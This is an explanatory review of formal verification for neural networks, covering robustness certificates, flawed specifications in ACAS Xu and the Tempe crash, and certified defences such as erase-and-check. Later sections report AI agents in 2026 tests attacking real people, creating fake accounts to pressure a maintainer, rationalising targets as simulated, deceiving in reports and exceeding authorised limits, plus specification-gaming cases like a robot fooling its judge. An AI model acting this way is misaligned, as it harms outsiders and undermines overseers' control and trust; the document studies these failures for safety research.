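| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

At the smaller radius, certification adds almost no mistakes on unaltered images of handwritten digits. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the network for 2/255 makes 2.4 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the ordinary network, and the one for 8/255 makes 5.2 times as many. These are still standard test conditions. Melis and colleagues, for example, built their 2026 method on the same code and kept the seven-layer design and the radii.

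Using several certified networks together would probably still leave some inputs uncertified. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Mao and colleagues found that the verifier could not certify 452 of 10,000 digits for any of the six networks. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been zero, so some images seem hard to certify whatever the training method.

The main alternative for larger networks is to use Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how quickly a network's scores can change. If an input change of length d can alter the margin by at most K × d, then a margin of m certifies a radius of m/K, and the verifier only has to run the network once. De Palma describes these methods as the unquestioned leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but according to Cullen and colleagues they work with fewer network designs than randomised smoothing and often give smaller certificates.

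Certificates have also reached much larger models. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified ImageNet classifiers with over a billion parameters, which improve on earlier results by 8% at an l2 radius of 1 and by 3% at 36/255. By comparison, Gowal and colleagues' certified ImageNet network of 2018 worked on images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. But the certified region remains small. An ImageNet photograph at the standard 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a change with an l2 size of 1, spread evenly, alters each number by only 0.0026, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

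## Can the properties people care about be written down?

A robustness certificate establishes only that a network's answer stays the same within a set distance of an input, however large that distance is. People usually want more, such as for an aircraft to avoid collisions or a car to stop for pedestrians. Researchers have had some success turning such goals into formulas when the inputs are a few physical quantities and the harm is easy to measure, but much less when the goal depends on what an image or a sentence means.

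### A valid proof of the wrong property

Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification captures what people want. A system can pass verification even when its specification fails validation.

Suppose a car brakes automatically for obstacles. A network with one hidden unit takes the distance d to the obstacle, in metres, and outputs how hard to brake, in metres per second squared:

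b = ReLU(8 − d/4).

The engineers want firm braking near an obstacle, so they write this specification:

for all d with 0 ≤ d ≤ 12, b ≥ 5.

The proof takes one line. Over this range 8 − d/4 lies between 5 and 8, so b is never below 5.

The car starts to brake 32 metres from the obstacle and brakes harder as it gets closer. Over the full 32 metres, braking reduces the square of its speed, measured in metres per second, by 256. A car that approaches at less than 16 metres per second therefore stops in time. One that approaches at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, hits the obstacle at √(400 − 256) = 12 metres per second. The proof is correct, but the engineers left speed out of the specification, and a better verifier would not have revealed this omission.

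They could instead require the distance to stay above zero for as long as the car is moving. That is much closer to what they want, but to prove it they would have to model the car's motion as well as the network. They would also be assuming that d is correct, which requires the sensors to have detected the obstacle.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known early example of a property with a clear safety meaning comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units across six hidden layers, that together take up less than three megabytes.

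Each network receives the distance ρ to another aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the system's own aircraft, and the two speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks runs.

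In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One of them, φ3, requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise clear of conflict. As a formula, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it is:

for all inputs with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest.

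The limits on these inputs describe a situation that a pilot would recognise, rather than a ball around an example, and the proof covers every encounter within them. Katz and colleagues proved φ3 for all 42 networks they tested it on, in just under eight hours of computing. They also proved five other properties for every network they tested them on, and had mixed results on the remaining four.

| Situation | Required output | Networks tested | Result |
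|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Clear of conflict scores at most 1500 | 45 | Proved for 41, unresolved for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | Clear of conflict is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Unresolved |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | False |

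Two properties turned out to be false, for different reasons. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable behaviour, so the mistake was in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The last row revealed a mistake in the network, which did not match the original table, and the plan was to retrain it. The verifier produced counterexamples in both cases, but people had to decide whether the property or the network was wrong.

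φ3 also leaves out a great deal. It forbids one advisory without requiring a good one, so a turn towards the intruder would satisfy it. And at the speeds it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in under a second. A strong turn, at three degrees per second, moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The usual definition of a near mid-air collision is a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet at the same altitude. If the two aircraft are level, one will therefore occur whatever the network advises. φ3 is a reasonable check on the network's consistency, but it says little about whether the system prevents collisions.

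Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the safety goal itself, that no encounter starting with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart would end in a near mid-air collision. They worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, to find the earlier positions that could have led to it. To make this feasible, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid so that they could simply run the networks at each grid point. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

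Bak and Tran's attempt to prove the rounded system safe usually failed within a minute. They replayed the failures on the original networks, without rounding, and the near-collisions still happened. In one of them, the system's own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random testing would have found few such cases. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant altitude contained 17 on average, and a batch with changing altitude usually contained none. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but they found a failure of the original system at 964 feet per second.

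In this field, people can write down most of what they care about, and doing so has exposed failures that the narrower properties missed. The goal still omits some things, such as needless alerts and intruders that turn.

The ACAS Xu properties were easy to state because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A photograph's pixels do not measure such things directly, so even with a verifier that can handle image networks, someone must still supply a property worth proving. Researchers continue to cite the ACAS Xu proofs as a promising sign. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method of Katz and colleagues to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, cites the proofs' success as evidence that its method could verify real-world networks.

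### DeepMind's properties beyond a constant answer

DeepMind's researchers tried to supply such properties. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, argued that the consequences of an error matter more than the error itself. A self-driving car may safely mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They extended verification to requirements of the form

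F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every input x in a stated set,

where f(x) is the network's output and F can be a curved function of both. They tried three examples.

The first concerned a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum slowed by friction. Such a pendulum cannot gain energy, so its predicted next state must satisfy

E(next state) ≤ E(current state), where E = mgh + ½ml²ω².

Here m is the pendulum's mass, g the strength of gravity, h its height, l its length and ω its angular speed. Qin and colleagues proved that the property holds under any change to the state of up to 0.02 for 70.00% of the test states. An exhaustive check on a fine grid put the true figure at 73.98%. For changes of up to 0.06, the method missed many more true cases, which widened the gap to 22 percentage points.

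They then compared two networks with similar accuracy on single steps. At a perturbation radius of 0.06, one network provably obeyed the energy rule in the neighbourhood of 64.16% of test states, and the other in the neighbourhood of 34.53%. Over 200 steps, the first network's predictions followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while the second's kept swinging. This is good evidence that a well-chosen property can reveal faults that an accuracy score misses. The requirement comes from physics, so it involves very little human judgement. But it is only part of what anyone wants from the network, because a network that always predicted a motionless hanging pendulum would also satisfy it.

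The second example depends much more on judgement. It limits how far an image classifier's answers may stray in meaning from the true label i:

Σ d(i, j) × P(j | x) ≤ 0.23.

P(j | x) is the probability that the network gives to label j, and d(i, j) is the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Qin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.23 so that different animals would count as similar, and so would different vehicles. For changes of up to 6/255 to CIFAR-10 images, they either proved that the property held or found a counterexample for all but 0.9% of the images. But similarity of meaning doesn't reliably indicate how harmful a mistake would be. Deer and birds are both animals, but a driver needs to brake much harder for a deer than for a bird.

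The third example was a system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. For two digits, the expected error in the total had to be at most 1. This requirement lets errors cancel, so reading 3 and 7 as 4 and 6 counts as perfect. It therefore suits someone who needs only the total, not what each customer paid. The method left fewer than 1.5% of cases unsettled at a perturbation size of 2/255, but about 13% at 6/255.

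In all three cases the set of inputs was still a norm ball around a test example. Qin and colleagues made the requirement on the output richer. They also wanted to cover every reasonable input, but they could not say what a reasonable input to a digit classifier is. The designers of ACAS Xu did not have this problem, because they could list the possible encounters. DeepMind's researchers also worked on probabilistic specifications, which limit how likely a violation is.

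### Synonyms, typing errors and missing words

For text, researchers could replace the norm ball with a set of changes that people understand. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Their specification required the answer to stay correct when someone replaces up to three words with synonyms, or mistypes up to three letters by hitting a neighbouring key.

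One sentence can have up to 1,436,026 variants with three typing errors, so checking them individually is slow. The classifier turns each word or letter into a list of numbers, so a simple box could be drawn around all the variants, but it would also contain sentences in which every word had changed. Huang and colleagues took the region spanned by the variants with a single change and stretched it threefold. The stretched region contains every variant with up to three changes and is much smaller than the box. Interval bounds can then cover it with little computation.

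The table gives accuracy on unaltered sentences and accuracy when a sentence counts only if the network gets every allowed variant right.

| Training | Letters: unaltered | Letters: every variant | Words: unaltered | Words: every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 10.3% | 84.8% | 69.8% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 25.8% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 76.5% |

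The adversarially trained letter network appeared to be 74.9% accurate under attack, but an exhaustive check found it was only 25.8% accurate. This strongly supports DeepMind's argument that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The proofs also cover changes that real writers make.

The human judgement here is in the list of synonyms, taken from a database called PPDB. The list allows "fails loudly in execution" to become "fails aloud in execution", which few people would write. The review is still negative, so it is fair to require the same answer, but nobody checked every pair in the database for every sentence. The list also omits paraphrases that change a sentence's structure. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues adjusted the numbers representing each word so that synonyms lay closer together, which made many more sentences provable. They used PPDB for this too, so a mistake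 in the database could affect both the network and the standard it had to meet.

It is harder to specify how a model should respond to deleted words, because a deletion can change the right answer. In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) required that a model not become more confident in its answer as words are removed. This is sensible when the missing words supported the answer, but a reader would be right to become more confident that a review is positive if "good but far too long" were cut to "good". *Text-CRS* (2023) certifies the simpler property that the answer stays the same when an attacker deletes up to a certain number of words, though that answer may be wrong if one of the deleted words is "not".

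### Systems that meet the wrong specification

All these specifications had gaps, but the networks had not learned to exploit them. Agents trained to maximise a reward often exploit gaps in its specification. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of about 60 cases in which a system satisfied the literal objective without doing what its designers intended.

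In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face when it was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same ones and never finished the race.

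A robustness certificate would not have caught either failure. If the Lego blocks had started in slightly different positions, an agent with such a certificate would still have turned the red one over. Verifying the stated objective would not have helped either, since turning the block over did raise its bottom face, as the objective required.

The Lego objective was too loose, whereas the mistaken ACAS Xu property was too strict. Acceptable behaviour violated the ACAS Xu property, so verification exposed the mistake. But a verifier reports only violations, so it does not flag unwanted behaviour that satisfies the specification. Verification can therefore help people find specifications that forbid too much, but it gives them little help with specifications that permit too much.

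Krakovna and colleagues give a fuller specification for the Lego task, which also requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to write once someone has seen the block upside down, but they are hard to think of beforehand. Anticipating such conditions matters more as agents improve, because a better agent is more likely to find a loophole.

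Some of the mistakes were in assumptions about the world. A simulated robot that was meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a fault in the simulator. Proofs about a system's behaviour in the world also rely on a model of that world, and they can fail if the model is wrong. Bak and Tran, for example, assumed an intruder that flies straight.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) measures specification problems in small simulated worlds. Each world has a second score, hidden from the agent, for the behaviour the designers really wanted. An agent that earns a high reward but a low hidden score has a specification problem. Outside a simulation, nobody has that second score, and anyone who did could use it as the specification.

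### The crash in Tempe

A fatal accident shows how such an assumption can matter on a public road. In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself at about 45 miles per hour in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the car's records.

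Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design of Uber's self-driving system "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a narrower limitation. The system predicted an object's path partly by assigning it a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, but it could still predict their path from their observed speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

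The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it treated her as standing still until it had tracked her again.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
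| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The car had enough room to stop. Within the system's braking limits, it could stop from 45 miles per hour in about 42 metres, and it was more than 100 metres away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. NTSB investigators found that when the system detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds remained, and braking could no longer prevent it. Because of false alarms, Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking for a second and to rely on the human operator, who was looking down. METRO Magazine reports that the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the immediate cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing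 factor.

A certificate on the classifier probably would not have caught the problem, even though the classifications kept changing. A certificate guarantees a constant answer only under small perturbations, and the sensor readings changed far more than that over several seconds as the car and the woman moved. A constant answer could also have been wrong. When the system did keep the same classification, as vehicle or as bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane and stay out of the car's way.

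It might have helped to specify a different property, that the system must keep using an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object. Engineers can state that precisely without defining a pedestrian, and after the crash Uber changed how its system used tracking history. As with the Lego block, though, someone had to recognize that the property was needed before it could be specified.

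### Specifying the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a way round the problem of defining a pedestrian. They list specification among five challenges for verified AI, and consider it hard, perhaps impossible, to write one for a component that recognises objects or does other tasks that rest on human judgement. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For a self-driving car, the requirement might be:

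at every moment while the car is moving, its distance from every object is at least d_min.

This property does not mention object classes, and the Tempe crash would have violated it whatever the classifier's output. Bak and Tran took the same step when they replaced properties of a single advisory with a requirement that no collision occur.

Seshia and colleagues say a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. They doubt that anyone could list all the relevant features of a city street in rush hour. If the model allows other road users to do almost anything, the verifier will report many crashes that no car could avoid. If the model leaves out things that road users actually do, the proof won't cover them. An engineer who assumed that pedestrians cross only at crossings could have produced a valid proof for a car that still hit the woman in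 Tempe.

As a remedy, they propose that designers identify what the proof assumes about the car's surroundings and have the car monitor those conditions as it drives. They report success only in simple cases. Monitoring would also depend on the sensors and on the software that interprets their readings. In Tempe, the sensors detected the woman but the software misinterpreted the readings.

### Partial and learned specifications

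One reply is that an incomplete specification can still be worth proving. The rule about distance leaves out comfort, speed and the route, and a parked car satisfies it, but obeying it would still prevent many deaths. Developers can measure the rest by ordinary testing, as with Hubinger's standard of acceptability. This reply is strong when people can describe a harm without describing the whole task, as they can for collisions. It is weaker for a classifier, because even a minimum standard for recognising pedestrians requires some way to tell which images show them.

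The other reply is to learn the specification, as Kohli and colleagues proposed. Seshia and colleagues also suggest inferring specifications from examples of behaviour, and add that a "likely specification" may be good enough for testing a learned component.

Learning has a real advantage, since people often find it easier to recognise a good result than to define one. A robot that learned to grasp objects from human feedback shows the risk. It held its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the person judging it was fooled. Suppose that developers had trained a model R of that person's approval, and that a verifier had proved

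R(what the camera shows) ≥ the passing score

for every starting position. The proof would establish that the robot always appears to succeed.

Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct such errors, for example after someone looks from another angle. A mistake in a learned specification therefore matters less in testing, where developers expect to revise the specification, than in a proof they intend to rely on. Each correction also changes R, so verification has to start again.

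## Do such guarantees reach language models and agents?

Most of the proofs described so far concern image classifiers or small networks with a handful of inputs. Much of current safety research concerns language models and the agents built from them, which use the models' text to run programs and act on other computers. Guarantees for these systems are limited. Researchers can prove properties of a filter that screens a language model's inputs, or of how likely a narrow chatbot is to produce a given reply. Such proofs would not have ruled out the conduct behind two widely reported safety failures of 2026.

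### The largest networks that verifiers handle

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a public competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part in the latest round. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

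The table gives the size of some of the networks in parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays within its safety limits |
| Text classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice meets stated conditions |
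| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes leave the label the same |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes leave the label the same |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes leave the label the same |

VGG-16, the largest, is an image classifier from 2014. Some of its problems allow a single pixel to change and others the whole image, with an average of 20 minutes for each problem. The developers of the leading language models rarely publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for download in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

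The gap is even wider for transformers, the type of network used in language models. Transformers multiply the values computed for one word by values computed for others, and such products are harder to bound than weighted sums followed by a ReLU. Of the two networks in the competition's vision transformer benchmark, one has only two layers and the other has three. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the networks, made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component because transformers are hard to verify. The networks classify 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the property being verified allows each pixel value to change by at most 1/255.

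Enlarging a network can also reduce what a verifier can prove about it. Kaulen trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers for certification at 2/255, one wider than the other, and ran α,β-CROWN on each test image for up to 1,000 seconds. The wider network was more accurate on unaltered images (85.37% against 83.54%), but its verified accuracy was lower (60.28% against 66.04%) and the verifier timed out on more images (14.33% against 6.58%).

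Methods that don't trace bounds through every layer, such as LipNeXt and randomised smoothing, can in principle work on a model of any size, so a large parameter count is less of an obstacle than it seems.

It is less clear what researchers should prove about a language model than about a classifier. A classifier outputs one of a few labels, so researchers can require the label to stay the same when the input changes slightly. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Two replies can be equally good without sharing a word, and changing a single word can reverse a reply's meaning. An unchanged reply is therefore a poor requirement, and certified defences for language models have aimed at narrower targets.

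### A lasting guarantee for simple agents

One of the competition's benchmarks does concern agents, though very simple ones. It covers control tasks in which the state of the system consists of two to six numbers. The designers train a network C, called a safety certificate, to mark out a set of safe states. If C(x) ≤ 0 means that the state x belongs to the set, a verifier has to prove two statements for every x in a bounded region:

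if C(x) ≤ 0, then x obeys the safety limits;

if C(x) ≤ 0, then C(next state) ≤ 0.

Each state in the set leads to another state in the set, so a system that starts there stays within the limits for as long as it runs. This guarantee is much better than a norm-ball certificate because it covers a whole region of states and any length of time, and it concerns the harm itself.

The proof works because the designers know the equations of motion and build them into the network that the verifier checks. Nobody has such equations for an agent that edits software or sends email, where the next state depends partly on how other people respond.

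### What takes the place of the norm ball in text

Words can't be changed by a small numerical amount, such as 1/255, the way pixel values can. Researchers who certify text models therefore either choose a set of permitted edits, as Huang and colleagues did with synonyms and typing errors, or define a region in the space of sentence embeddings.

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, takes the second approach. It includes a classifier that recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is human, and another for medical queries. Its designers altered the letters and words of each sentence and used a language model to rephrase it. Another model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The designers computed the smallest box containing all the versions, and a verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same label throughout the box.

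The proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. Nobody has therefore proved that a new rewording of the same question will fall inside the box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to filter inputs to larger language systems. That is a sensible use, but the protection depends on how well a sample of rewordings represents the ways people write.

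### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar and colleagues, 2023) provides a stronger guarantee about filters. It addresses attackers who add tokens, often meaningless ones, to a harmful request so that a safety filter or the model itself no longer treats it as harmful. The defence, called erase-and-check, removes tokens from each incoming prompt and runs the filter on what remains.

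Suppose the attacker can add up to d tokens at the end. Write h(P) = 1 if the filter flags the prompt P as harmful and 0 if it does not. Erase-and-check flags P if

h(P with its last i tokens removed) = 1 for some i from 0 to d.

If the filter flags a harmful prompt P, erase-and-check is guaranteed to also flag P followed by any string of up to d tokens. This is because if an attacker adds i tokens, removing the last i tokens restores P, which the filter flags.

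This argument doesn't depend on the filter's size or design, so it applies to a large language model as well as a small classifier. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and the filter rules them all out by checking 21 texts.

The number of texts to check grows quickly if the attacker can put tokens in other places, because the defence must try removing them from every place they might be. For a prompt that is 50 tokens long when it arrives, the numbers are as follows.

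| Where the attacker can add tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 148 | 811 |
| In any separate places | 20,876 | More than 100 trillion |

Kumar and colleagues name running time as the main limitation. They also found that checking more texts makes the defence more likely to flag a harmless prompt, since each check can produce a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would produce a false alarm for 6% of harmless prompts and 811 checks for 91%. The mistakes are not independent, because the texts overlap, but the risk still grows with more checks. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens added at the end, the defence was guaranteed to catch more than 90% of the harmful prompts tested and let through more than 90% of the harmless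 ones.

Like a robustness certificate, this guarantee covers only inputs close to a particular one. It therefore has the same weakness that Gilmer and colleagues found in norm balls, because someone who wants harmful instructions does not have to keep the original request intact. They can reword it, split it into innocent-looking parts or write something new. None of these is within d added tokens of a prompt the filter flags, so the guarantee does not apply if the filter misjudges them.

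### Bounding what a chatbot can say

A later defence drops the limit on the attacker altogether. Emde and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That!*, considered chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering questions about tax. Alongside the main language model L, the developer trains a small model G on text about tax alone. When a user sends a prompt x, L proposes a reply y, and the system accepts it only if

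L(y | x) ≤ c × G(y),

where L(y | x) is the probability that L gives this reply to this prompt, G(y) is the probability that G would write it without seeing any prompt, and c is a number the developer sets. If the reply fails, L tries again, up to T times, after which the system declines to answer.

On any one attempt, the chance that L proposes y and the system accepts it is at most c × G(y). Over T attempts it is at most

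T × c × G(y).

This bound does not depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt. If G gives a dangerous reply a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, c is 10¹⁰ and T is 5, then no prompt can make the system produce that reply with a probability above 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

The guarantee covers one exact wording at a time, but a dangerous instruction can be worded in many ways. If there were 10²⁵ wordings, each with the same bound, the bound on the probability of producing any of them would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁵. That might still be good enough for a tax chatbot. The guarantee helps much less with a general assistant, whose legitimate replies include chemistry, medicine and computer code, because a model G trained on all of those would no longer assign dangerous text a low probability.

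### Failures that began with an ordinary prompt

Both defences assume a user who is trying to make a model misbehave. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, encountered a different problem in a cybersecurity exercise that required agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In ten of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to its model Claude Mythos 5.

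AISI (2026) found that, in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The agent was pursuing an ordinary task by means its testers had not intended, and nobody had altered the prompt to cause this.

AISI made the test conditions unusually permissive by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the safeguards against cyberattacks in Anthropic's general-release models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, and that the researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood its actions to be real. The Record reports that AISI accepted that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree". Nine runs in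 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would do such things in ordinary use.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI then studied the model in simulated copies of the exercise. Their *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This makes an innocent misunderstanding a less convincing explanation, but it does not establish the model's aim. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks at a higher rate than two of its predecessors.

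In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had seen high levels of deception and that the model would go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for directions. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) says the concerns were whether the model would stay within authorised limits and accurately report its actions.

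Ordinary testing was enough to reveal that something was wrong in these cases. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, and OpenAI's internal tests caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. DeepMind's researchers had based their case for proof in 2018 and 2019 on failures too rare for testing to find, such as one fall in 110,000 runs.

But AISI's test put outsiders at risk while revealing the problem. Christiano wanted more than tests because some first failures may be impossible to undo, and this case supports his reasoning. An agent that could do serious damage during its evaluation needs a safeguard that works before anyone runs it.

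### What a specification would have had to exclude

Suppose AISI had owned a verifier able to prove anything true about Mythos 5. It would still have needed a property to give it.

Constancy would have been no use. An agent that attacks the maintainer under every slight rewording of the task has a perfectly stable answer. A requirement about harm comes closer:

in every situation, the agent takes no action that harms a person outside the exercise.

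This is what people wanted, but a verifier would need a definition of harm and some way to tell which people are real. One could avoid the second difficulty by referring to the agent's own beliefs:

if the agent believes that a target is real, it does not attack it.

An agent that convinces itself for bad reasons that its targets are simulated still satisfies this rule, and Mythos 5 often reasoned this way. It is also unclear what would count as the agent's belief, because its answers to direct questions did not match its behavior.

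A rule about actions is easier to state, such as one forbidding the agent to contact any address outside a fixed list. Engineers can enforce this rule with a firewall, and they could prove the firewall's software correct without examining the model. The firewall would have prevented the July incident, because the attack needed the internet. But it would also block legitimate uses of the internet, which is acceptable in a test and much less so for an assistant whose job is to search for information or maintain software.

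Even a rule like this depends on assumptions about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. In each, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A proof that assumed the test environment was isolated would have been valid, but it would have protected nobody because the assumption was false.

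Similarly, part of the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra can be specified precisely. A developer could compare an agent's report with a log of its actions and require every logged action to appear in the report. But an agent could meet this requirement and still mislead, for instance by listing a forbidden action under a harmless description. Checking honesty in full therefore requires judging what the report would lead a reader to believe.

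None of this requires a theory of the agent's aims, and certificates cannot reveal those aims, even with many certificates around many inputs. Suppose two agents produce the same outputs everywhere inside the certified regions, but one pursues the task its developers intended, while the other pursues a high score and will cheat wherever cheating works and the inputs look unlike its tests. A certificate depends only on the outputs inside its own region, so every certificate that holds for one agent holds for the other. The agents differ only outside those regions, where an agent at work spends nearly all its time.

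Good behaviour in tests is still some evidence of good aims, because training may be more likely to produce one kind of agent than the other. A certificate adds very little to that evidence, because it only extends an observation to almost identical inputs, where both kinds of agent would most likely have behaved the same way.

### Proofs about plans instead of networks

The most ambitious reply is to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world instead of about its network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

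Its authors include Christian Szegedy, who led the 2013 paper on adversarial examples; Clark Barrett, who helped write *Reluplex*; and Sanjit Seshia, who had proposed specifying the behaviour of a whole system rather than a component. They argue that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe when its risk is above some level.

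In the strongest version of the idea, an untrusted AI proposes a plan along with a proof that the plan is safe. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the plan is carried out only if the proof passes. The plan's safety does not depend on how the AI found it, so the AI can have a trillion parameters and any aims. Scale is therefore no longer an obstacle to extending verification from VGG-16 to language models.

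In AISI's exercise, such a checker would have blocked the malicious code unless the agent could prove that submitting it was acceptable. It would not have needed to detect deception or determine what the agent believed. This is an advantage over both testing and norm-ball certificates, since the checker blocks any action that the agent has not proved acceptable.

The world model carries the weight instead. Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the probability of harm over n steps is at most δ. Suppose also that at each step the model's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most η, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than that. The true probability of harm is then at most

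δ + nη.

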